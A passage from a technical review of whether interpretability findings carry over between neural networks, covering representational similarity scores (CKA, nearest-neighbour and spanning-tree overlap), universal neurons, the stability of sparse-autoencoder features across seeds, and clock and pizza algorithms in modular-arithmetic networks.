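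The position of these heads was much less consistent than their timing. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token head usually formed in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers but little other pattern. When Trott instead measured attention to the previous token relative to a token's attention to itself, the timing results held but the positional results did not. A forecaster could therefore reasonably predict when in training these heads will form, but has less basis for predicting the layer.

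Trott measured only where the heads attend. He didn't ablate them, so the study doesn't show that they have the same function across the models, and he considers function the most important axis of comparison.

### Scores that compare whole layers

Another approach compares whole layers instead of searching for matching parts. A researcher gives two models the same inputs, records the activations at one layer of each, and calculates a single number for how similar the two sets are. A useful score should ignore arbitrary differences, such as the order of the neurons or a rotation of the residual stream. It also has to work when the models have different numbers of activations per layer.

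The most common choice is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA. The researcher puts one model's activations in a table *X*, with a row for each input and a column for each dimension, and the other model's in a table *Y*. After subtracting each column's average, which gives $X_c$ and $Y_c$, the score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X_c^{\top}Y_c\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_c^{\top}X_c\rVert_F\,\lVert Y_c^{\top}Y_c\rVert_F}$$

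The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when inputs that lie in similar directions in one model also do so in the other. Rotating either set of activations does not change the score.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses less information. For each input *i*, the researcher lists the *k* inputs whose activations are closest to it in the first model, $N_X(i)$, and in the second, $N_Y(i)$, and works out what fraction of the neighbours appear on both lists:

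$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

For example, two models might each have a single activation and receive the same four inputs. The first model places "cat" at 0, "dog" at 1, "car" at 10 and "truck" at 11. The second places "cat" at 0, "dog" at 1, "truck" at 3 and "car" at 6. With *k* = 1, "cat" and "dog" are each other's nearest neighbours in both models, and the nearest neighbour of "car" is "truck" in both. But the nearest neighbour of "truck" is "car" in the first model and "dog" in the second. Three of the four neighbours match, so the overlap is 0.75. Linear CKA on the same numbers is about 0.72.

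An overlap of 0.75 is less impressive than it looks, because each input has only three possible neighbours and random choices would agree a third of the time. In general, the chance level for *k* neighbours and *n* inputs is *k*/(*n* − 1), which is just under 0.01 for 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola used scores like these to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learns from images and another from text. They compared vision models with language models on pictures and their captions, and found that the more capable language models had activations more similar to those of the vision models. If they are right, interpretability findings might carry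 over more easily between large models than between small ones.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that part of this trend comes from the measurements. Larger models are wider and deeper, and both raise similarity scores even when the representations have no real similarity.

Wider tables have more pairs of columns that can correlate by accident. Even if *X* and *Y* are unrelated noise, the entries of $X_c^{\top}Y_c$ are not exactly zero, and CKA adds up the squares of all of them. For independent random numbers with *n* inputs and *d* columns in each table, CKA is roughly *d*/(*n* + *d*). Two unrelated sets of activations therefore score about 0.5 when there are as many dimensions as inputs, and about 0.89 when there are eight times as many, a ratio that the comparisons in question reached. Width also inflates the score when the similarity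 is real. Gröger and colleagues prove that, in a simple model with a shared signal, CKA approaches 1 as width grows with the number of inputs fixed, however weak the signal is. Nearest-neighbour overlap is much less affected by width, since its chance level doesn't depend on *d*.

Depth matters because researchers usually don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model gives 768 pairs, and even if every match were accidental, the highest score would be well above the average. Deeper models also tend to be wider, and width inflates the individual scores from which the best is chosen.

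Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring what the whole procedure gives when the inputs no longer correspond:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one model, so that the activations for a picture of a bridge might now line up with the caption for a frog. Use the same shuffle for all of that model's layers.
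3. Recalculate every score and again keep the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times, and find the threshold *τ* that only about 5 percent of the results exceed.
5. Rescale the original score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

If the best match scores 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the calibrated score is 0.20. With a threshold of 0.62, it would be 0. The shuffle keeps each model's width, depth and spread of activations but destroys any agreement about particular inputs. Taking the highest score again in step 3 is essential, because deeper models still scored higher when the researchers calibrated each pair of layers separately and took the maximum afterwards.

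They then repeated the 2024 experiment with 1,024 image–caption pairs and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a version of CKA with a built-in correction for small samples, the correlation fell from 0.65 to about zero. For nearest-neighbour overlap, it barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. All 204 pairings still scored above chance on both kinds of measure, so vision and language models do have something in common. But calibration removed most of the evidence that the overall geometry becomes more similar as models improve.

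Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The trend with capability was clearest for the 10 nearest neighbours and flattened for the nearest 100. They found no significant agreement for most pairings when they used a variant of CKA that depends on the exact distances between close neighbours. They present their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours.

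### Neighbours, trees and distances

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues object that comparing nearest-neighbour overlap with CKA changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances and compares the two models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs. With *n* inputs, each tree has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both trees. In the four-word example, the first model's tree links "cat" to "dog", "dog" to "car" and "car" to "truck". The second model's tree has "dog" to "truck" in place of "dog" to "car", so two of the three links match.

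On the same 204 pairings, with the same shuffling procedure, tree overlap also tended to rise with model size. The pairings ranked in nearly the same order by tree overlap as by neighbour overlap, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues take this to mean that convergence is not only local. However, some agreement between the two measures is expected, because the link from each input to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the tree, so a good part of the "global" score repeats local information.

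Their other result doesn't have this weakness. They kept the matching links but gave each one less weight the more its length differed between the models:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

$D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the lengths of the link in the two models, after putting both on a common scale. *τ* now sets how strict the comparison is. If the lengths differ by 10 percent, the link keeps about 91 percent of its weight at *τ* = 1, 39 percent at *τ* = 0.1 and practically nothing at *τ* = 0.01. Across the 204 pairings, the neighbour score kept 86, 39 and 6 percent of its original value at these settings, and the tree score kept 83, 35 and 5.5 percent.

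A stricter rule can only lower the score, so the fall itself is less informative than the change in the trend with model size. That upward trend flattened as the rule became stricter, for both neighbours and trees. The models seem to converge on which inputs belong together, and much less on how far apart those inputs are. The local measure (neighbours) and the global measure (trees) diverged only under very strict rules. At *τ* = 0.0001, 90 percent of pairings were still above chance for neighbours, compared with 40 percent for trees.

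These studies made their comparisons after the fact, on models that researchers had already compared many times. They also compared activations as a whole. Finding that two models represent the same inputs as similar gives some evidence about what the models distinguish, but very little about which heads and neurons are responsible.

### From similar activations to shared circuits

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, draw a conclusion about circuits. They tested 16 language models from 8 families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They trained probes on each model's activations to predict whether it would answer correctly, and split the model at the first layer where a probe beat chance. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

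Usama and Chang infer that findings about circuits that process the input, such as induction heads, should generalise across architectures, and that findings about reasoning circuits in late layers probably won't. If they're right, a forecaster could use a similarity score to decide which claims to extend to another model. But they didn't look for any circuit in a second model, so their inference rests on the similarity scores.

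Their own baseline makes the first half of it doubtful. Versions of the models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, while trained models compared in the same way averaged 0.612. Untrained networks have no induction heads, so if two of them can score 0.864, a score of 0.875 gives little reason to expect induction heads in both models. Many transformers do have induction heads, but researchers know this from looking for them.

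Width can't fully explain the baseline, since the nearest neighbours of untrained models also overlapped more than those of trained ones (0.592 against 0.435). Chance would give less than 0.01. Untrained networks preserve some of the structure of the text they receive, and they do so in similar ways. Shuffling the inputs removes accidental similarity but not this kind. A researcher who wants to know what training contributed also needs random-weight copies of both models, like those Méloux and colleagues used for probes.

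The low score in later layers is also weak evidence about whether the models share a mechanism, because activations and computation can be only loosely connected. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden neurons to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The networks reached two families of solutions whose representational geometries were nearly uncorrelated. The researchers then took a network from one family and added a neuron with zero output weights, which responded to the input but had no effect on the answer. By duplicating and enlarging this neuron, they made the network's activations resemble those of the other family while its output stayed exactly the same.

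So two networks can look similar or different regardless of whether they compute the same function. The proofs cover networks with one hidden layer, and the ambiguity shrinks if training favours small weights, because that discourages useless neurons. Large language models may be less extreme than these constructed cases. Still, CKA weights every direction by how much the activations vary along it, whether or not later layers use that direction, so a circuit of three heads could be present in both models and barely affect the score.

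The dividing line is also questionable, because the first layer where a probe can predict success may only be where the difficulty of the question becomes readable, rather than where the model settles on an answer. Usama and Chang also report an average CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers" in another comparison, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision point. They report the drop only in CKA, without calibrating for width or adding a nearest-neighbour check.

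Some of their other results better show what a forecaster can learn from similarity scores. Models were more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern. Pairs of models also had more similar activations on questions where they gave different answers (0.951) than where they gave the same one (0.906). When the researchers removed the directions that best predicted a correct answer, between 1.5 and 5.5 percent of answers changed, depending on which questions they used, so most of the information a probe could read was unnecessary for the models' answers.

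Usama and Chang may still be right that early circuits carry over to other models better than late ones. To test this, a researcher could choose several well-studied circuits from the early layers of one model and several from its late layers, predict which will appear in a second model, and run the same ablations on both models.

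## Neurons and sparse-autoencoder features across random seeds

A general claim about a kind of model should at least hold across models that differ only in their random seed. If a neuron appears in one GPT-2 but not in another trained with a different seed, there is little reason to expect it in a larger model or another company's. Researchers have tested whether single neurons and sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features recur across seeds.

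SAEs complicate the test because each SAE is a trained network with its own seed. Two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different dictionaries. So when the SAEs of two models differ, the cause may be the models, the SAEs or both.

### Universal neurons

Only the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so researchers can compare neurons across seeds without first undoing a rotation. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared neurons across five seeds each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in another model whose activations correlated most closely with its own over 100 million tokens of text.

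To allow for lucky matches among tens of thousands of candidates, Gurnee and colleagues searched again after replacing the neurons in each layer of the second model with random mixtures of them. A mixed layer carries the same information, but no longer in individual neurons. A neuron's excess correlation is the gap between the two searches, averaged over the four other models:

$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m}-\max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\right)$$

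Here $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation of neuron *i* with neuron *j* of model *m*, and $\bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is its correlation with mixture *j*. The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. This rule is strict enough to exclude neurons that clearly have a similar neuron in the second model. For example, a neuron that correlates at 0.8 with its best match and at 0.4 with the best mixture doesn't count, because the difference is only 0.4.

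In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3 percent. The share was about the same in Pythia-160m but 4.16 percent in GPT2-small. Although Pythia-160m and GPT2-small are similar in size, predicting the share in one from the share in the other would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

The universal neurons usually had a clear meaning. One is active in medical text, another when the previous token contains a comma, and a third makes the model less likely to produce numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. A neuron with a close match in one other seed tended to have one in all of them, often at a similar depth. Universal neurons also have large weights and activate rarely but strongly. Gurnee and colleagues made their comparison after the fact, but a researcher could measure weights and activations in a single model, use them to predict which neurons are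 most likely to recur, and then train a new seed to check.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, studied when these neurons form by examining five seeds of GPT-2 small a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74 to 5.56 and then 5.71 percent, so most of them had formed by the first checkpoint. More than 80 percent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90 percent were. These shares are a little higher than the 4.16 percent in the earlier study, perhaps because Nandan and colleagues compared two models at a time instead of averaging over four.

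Nandan and colleagues also set the output of all the universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions substantially, most of all when the neurons were in the first layer. Doing the same to the non-universal neurons changed the predictions very little. They write that this control included all the non-universal neurons, but then GPT-2 small would work almost as well without 94 percent of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. If the control was a smaller sample, its size matters, and they don't give it. A fair control would have the same number of neurons, from the same layers and with equally large weights, because large weights alone could explain much of the difference.

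### Two SAEs trained on one model

Given an activation vector *x*, an SAE first calculates a long list of numbers *f* and then rebuilds *x* from it:

$$f=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function *σ* sets most entries of *f* to zero. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls each entry a latent, to distinguish it from the features that the model may represent. Each latent has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction.

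Latents have no natural order, so researchers must pair them up before comparing two SAEs. They usually measure how close two vectors are by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

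Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 32,768 latents each were trained on one MLP layer of Pythia-160m, using the same data in the same order. They differed only in their starting weights, yet shared only 42 percent of their latents. After seven more were trained, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. On a larger model, Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30 percent.

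Many of the unshared latents were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict quite accurately where the latent would be active. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might have concluded that Pythia-160m has no feature for these country names.

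The overlap fell when the SAEs had more latents and rose when they trained for longer. A TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest latent values for each token and sets the rest to zero. Older SAEs instead keep most latents at zero by penalizing the total activation (an L1 penalty), and Paulo and Belrose found that these agreed more across seeds. They conclude that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

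### Unstable features in reproducible subspaces

A latent may fail to reappear in a second SAE because that SAE missed that part of the activations or divided it differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried to distinguish these two explanations by training 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a match, meaning a latent whose decoder vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original latent's. They called a latent stable if at least 95 percent of the other SAEs had a match, and unstable if at most 5 percent did.

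The average latent reappeared about 75 percent of the time. More than half of the latents were stable, and about a tenth were unstable. In GPT-2, these proportions depended on the type of SAE. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each latent.

| SAE type | Latents active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
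| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable SAE in the table also reconstructs the activations worst. Training the TopK SAE for longer reduced its unstable share, but only to about 8 percent.

Removing a set of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number compensated for unstable latents being active less often. Unstable latents tended to respond to surface details. Automatic descriptions mentioned a substring for 38.9 percent of them, compared with 11.3 percent of the stable ones. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88 percent accuracy from their descriptions alone. A researcher with a single SAE can therefore make a fairly good guess about which of its latents would also appear in another SAE.

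SAEs trained with different seeds rarely learned the same unstable latents, but those latents occupied the same region of activation space. Their decoder vectors spread over fewer dimensions than those of stable latents, and the main directions of one SAE's unstable latents described another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as that SAE's own main directions did. To show how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space and placed 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but any one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Two directions are enough to describe a plane, so an SAE can cover it equally well in many ways without recovering those 20 features.

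The region in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane. By the researchers' measure, its effective size is about 60 percent of the available dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60 percent of the squared length of a typical vector. A prediction that a new SAE will recover the region should therefore count as correct only if the SAE captures well over 60 percent. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their example shows one possible cause of instability and may not explain every unstable latent.

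Their method can distinguish a trained model from a random one. When they trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that were stable across seeds collapsed, although many latents still got convincing automatic descriptions. Stability across SAE seeds is therefore better evidence than a plausible description that a feature reflects something the model learned.

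All of these results come from comparing already trained SAEs on a single model, but they also give a baseline for comparing two models. If two SAEs on one model share 42 percent of their latents, a 40 percent overlap between SAEs on two different models is little evidence that the models differ.

### Comparing the SAEs of different models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to compare SAEs across models in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared models of different sizes or generations, such as Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, so the models differed in more than their seed. They expected each model to use its own coordinates, so they matched latents by their activations instead of their directions. They ran the same text through both models and paired each latent with the one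 in the other SAE whose activations correlated best with its own.

They then tested whether the paired latents were arranged similarly. One measure, SVCCA, finds combinations of coordinates in the two dictionaries that correlate as closely as possible across the pairs, and averages those correlations. Rotating either dictionary leaves the score unchanged. The score was 0.70 between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.009 when they paired the same latents at random. A second measure, which compares distances between latents, gave only 0.195, though random pairing gave almost zero.

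Lan and colleagues computed these scores after discarding pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs whose most strongly activating tokens had no word in common, and cases where several latents had the same partner. In most comparisons, 10 to 30 percent of the pairs remained. So latents that respond to the same words have similar arrangements in two models, but this is little evidence of how much of one dictionary a researcher should expect to find in another.

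### One rotation between two seeds

*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, which the independent researcher Jordan McCann published in May 2026, moves a whole SAE from one seed to another. McCann tested nine seeds of Pythia-70m and several seeds of a tiny two-layer transformer that checks nested brackets. The score was explained variance:

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\text{average of }\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

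A perfect reconstruction scores 1, an SAE that always returns the average activation $\bar{x}$ scores 0, and a worse SAE scores below 0. When McCann applied an SAE trained on one Pythia-70m seed to the activations of another, the average score was negative from the third layer onward and fell as low as −2.11.

McCann then rotated the second model's activations before giving them to the SAE, using the orthogonal Procrustes method to find the rotation. The method takes two tables of activations for the same text, $A_1$ from the first model and $A_2$ from the second, with one row per token and each column's average subtracted. It looks for the rotation (or reflection) that brings the second table as close as possible to the first:

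$$R=\arg\min_{O^{\top}O=I}\lVert A_2O-A_1\rVert_F$$

The solution needs no trial and error. Write $A_2^{\top}A_1$ as $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, its singular value decomposition, and the best rotation is $R=UV^{\top}$.

For example, suppose a model has two activations and places four words at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A model trained from another seed places the same words at (0, 2), (0, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). A clockwise quarter turn moves the second set onto the first. A rotation can't stretch one direction or merge two, so no rotation would have matched the sets if the second model had placed the words in a different pattern.

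After this correction, the SAE explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance in the other Pythia-70m seeds. The rotations looked like random draws from all possible rotations of a 512-dimensional space. McCann relies largely on these results to claim that the seeds compute the same function up to a rotation.

This evidence comes from transfer through a fitted map, and the recovered score is less informative than it seems. In the tiny transformer, McCann also ran the SAE on Gaussian noise with the same mean and correlations between coordinates as the real activations. The SAE explained 94 to 98 percent of the variance in the noise, compared with 97 to 99 percent for real activations from another seed after rotation. A high score therefore shows mainly that the rotation aligns the directions in which activations vary most. The rotation's random appearance isn't evidence of a shared function either,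 because fitting a rotation between two unrelated sets of noise also produces one that looks random.

A better test is whether each latent is active on the same tokens in both models. Without the rotation, a latent's activations on two Pythia-70m seeds hardly correlated (0.01 to 0.08 on average, depending on the layer). The rotation raised these averages to between 0.25 and 0.44, and 15 to 51 percent of latents then correlated above 0.5. The rotation clearly recovers some information about individual features, but a large share of the latents still behave differently in the new model.

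McCann's results for the tiny transformer also count against the strong version of the claim. After aligning models trained from two seeds as well as possible, McCann used the effect of removing each component from one model to predict the effect of removing its counterpart from the other. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.52 to 0.69, far below the pass mark of 0.99 that McCann had set in advance.

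### Matching directions in rotated coordinates

McCann reports another result that is hard to reconcile with the rotation. Before any rotation, at least 99 percent of latents in Pythia-70m's intermediate layers had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity above 0.5 to one in another seed's SAE. The average best cosine similarity was between 0.91 and 0.93. The paper's headline figure of 98 percent comes from the tiny transformer.

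If the two models' coordinates differ by a random rotation, the directions shouldn't match. In 512 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. An SAE with eight latents per dimension has 4,096 directions, and if these were random, the best match for a given vector would typically have a cosine of only about 0.16.

McCann answers that the decoder vectors line up while the encoder reads from rotated coordinates. But an SAE's encoder and decoder work in the same coordinates, because the decoder has to rebuild the activations that the encoder received, so rotating the activations rotates both vectors. In the four-word example, an SAE for the first model could have a latent that reads and writes the first word along the horizontal axis. In the second model that word lies on the vertical axis, so a latent that reconstructs it has to read and write along the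 vertical axis. Later in the paper, McCann writes that feature directions disagree without the rotation, which fits the rotation account but contradicts the 99 percent figure.

One possible explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights. Latents that training had barely moved would then match almost perfectly, whatever the two models had learned. McCann doesn't say how the SAEs were initialised. A shared start is plausible, since Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect that this produced some of the matches another group had found between layers. Retraining McCann's SAEs from different starting weights would be an easy check. If the rotation account is right, the average best cosine should then be near 0.16 before the rotation and much higher after it.

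McCann calls the high cosine the standard evidence for universal SAE features and attributes it to several earlier papers, which don't support this description. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs of different sizes on one model, Claude 3 Sonnet, so they had no second model to compare. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 models of several sizes and judged them mainly by how well they reconstruct activations. Activations in the 2-billion-parameter model have 2,304 coordinates and those in the 9-billion-parameter model have 3,584, so the cosine between a direction in one and a direction in the other isn't defined.

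McCann also says that Lan and colleagues relied almost entirely on cosine similarity, but they chose measures that ignore rotation. They paired features by activation correlation, a method they credit to an earlier Anthropic study of one-layer models that is also on McCann's list. McCann is still right to warn that matching decoder vectors don't show that an SAE will work on another model. Comparing raw directions makes sense for two SAEs trained on the same model, as in Paulo and Belrose's study, because those SAEs share the model's coordinates.

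### Forecasts for a new seed

If someone trained a sixth GPT2-medium, a forecaster could reasonably predict that between 1 and 2 percent of its neurons would be universal by Gurnee and colleagues' rule. It's also fairly safe to predict that the new model would have counterparts to the comma neuron and most of the other neurons that recur in the first five seeds. But if a neuron were picked at random from one of the first five models, probably no single neuron in the new model would match it closely.

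SAE features need more care, because none of these studies measured both how often a feature reappears in a new model and how often it reappears in a second SAE trained on the original model. A forecaster can do both by training several SAEs on the original model with different seeds and making predictions only about the latents that appear in nearly all of them. The forecast should also name the type and size of SAE, since changing from an L1 penalty to TopK lowered the share of stable latents in GPT-2 from 81 to 52 percent. If a latent is missing from the new model's SAE, the forecaster should train a few more SAEs on that model before concluding that it lacks the feature.

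Predictions about subspaces are more likely to succeed but can be too easy. A forecast that a rotated SAE will explain 85 percent of the variance in a new Pythia-70m would probably come true, and might even if the individual features didn't carry over. It would be more informative to fit the rotation on one set of texts and predict that, on a different set, at least 15 percent of latents in every layer will have activations that correlate above 0.5 between the two models. McCann's nine seeds barely reached 15 percent in the worst layer, so a tenth seed could fall short.

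## Small networks that learn arithmetic

Small networks that do arithmetic are good for testing general claims, because researchers can train hundreds of them with little computing power and work out nearly everything they compute. The usual task is modular addition. The network receives two whole numbers and has to give the remainder after dividing their sum by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 12 this is clock arithmetic, so 8 + 6 gives 2. Since 2023 researchers have proposed several explanations of these networks, and most had to change when someone tried them on networks that earlier work hadn't covered.

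### The clock algorithm

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call its method the clock algorithm. The network gives each number a vector, its embedding, and these vectors lie around a circle. With a modulus of 12, neighbouring numbers are 30° apart, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The two angles add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2.

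The network stores coordinates rather than angles, so it has to add the angles indirectly:

$$\cos(A+B)=\cos A\cos B-\sin A\sin B,\qquad \sin(A+B)=\sin A\cos B+\cos A\sin B$$

The coordinates of 8 are (−0.5, −0.87) and those of 6 are (−1, 0). The formulas combine them into (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°. To use the formulas, the network must multiply one input's coordinates by the other's, which an attention layer can do.

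The right answer, 2, then gets a logit of 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, which is only slightly lower. Networks therefore use several circles with different frequencies, where the frequency is how many times the numbers wind around the circle. At frequency 5, neighbours are 150° apart, so 1 and 3 get −0.87 on that circle. Adding the logits from the two circles gives 2 a total of 2, and 1 and 3 a total of 0.

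### The pizza algorithm

The pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint of the two vectors. For 8 and 6 this is (−0.75, −0.43), which is at 210°, halfway between 240° and 180°. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same angle as 60°, so the answer is again 2. The midpoints of all pairs that sum to 2 lie on one line through the centre, and the region around that line looks like two opposite slices of pizza. The network can double the angle without multiplying the inputs because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is roughly cos 2*t*, and ReLU neurons, which turn negative values into zero, can easily compute absolute values.

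The midpoint moves towards the centre as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. Its distance from the centre is 1 for 7 + 7, 0.87 for 8 + 6 and 0 for 4 + 10, although all three have the answer 2. The midpoint for 5 + 11 is also at the centre, but the answer is 4, so a network with only this circle can't distinguish 4 + 10 from 5 + 11.

If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the logits for a possible answer *c* are

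$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad Q_{\text{pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

In a pizza network, but not in a clock network, the logit of the correct answer should depend on the difference between the inputs.

Zhong and colleagues checked this in two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed so that every position counted equally. They scored each network on a scale where 0 means the difference between the inputs fully determines the correct logit, and values near 1 mean the difference hardly matters. The ordinary network scored 0.85 and the fixed-attention network 0.17. When they kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in its logits and the clock formula 75 percent. They also compared how the logits respond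 to small changes in each input's embedding. In a pizza network, these responses should be the same for both inputs. They were 99 percent similar with fixed attention but only 33 percent with ordinary attention.

They then trained many more transformers, varying the width and how much of the attention was learned. At a given width, the algorithm changed sharply from pizza to clock as the share of learned attention rose, and in wider networks the change came at a higher share. Some networks seemed to combine the two. This replication in new models refuted the simplest general claim, because a researcher who had studied one clock network and expected similar networks to work the same way would often have been wrong.

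Circular embeddings are less common than *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) suggests when it calls them "a robust empirical regularity". Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained passed their strict test for circular embeddings, and with two to four layers the share was between 6 and 12 percent.

### One algorithm for many groups

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the clock to other groups. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. One example is S5, the group of all 120 ways to reorder five objects. Doing one reordering after another is equivalent to a single reordering, which the network has to output.

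A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network works in three steps:

1. It converts the inputs *a* and *b* into their matrices.
2. It multiplies the matrices, which gives the matrix for the combination *ab*.
3. For each possible answer *c*, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes *c* and adds up the diagonal entries. This sum, the trace, is largest when *c* is the right answer.

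For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), twice the clock's formula.

The researchers worked out one S5 network in detail. Two representations explained about 85 percent of the variance in its logits, and removing the rest did not hurt its performance. They then took the same measurements in networks trained on seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds each, and concluded that all of them used the algorithm.

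But most groups have several basic representations, and networks differed in which ones they learned. Across 50 seeds on S5, the most common combination was two representations, but some networks learned more. A simple representation that records only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps consistently came early, but the order of the others varied. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to favour representations with smaller matrices, but matrix size predicted poorly which ones they learned. For example, networks learned one representation with four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size.

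They therefore distinguish two forms of universality. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, models share underlying principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Their results support the weak form and count against the strong one. For a new S5 network, a forecaster could list the representations it might learn but couldn't confidently predict which ones it would. The evidence again comes from replication and depends on having identified the right algorithm.

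### Two explanations of the same networks

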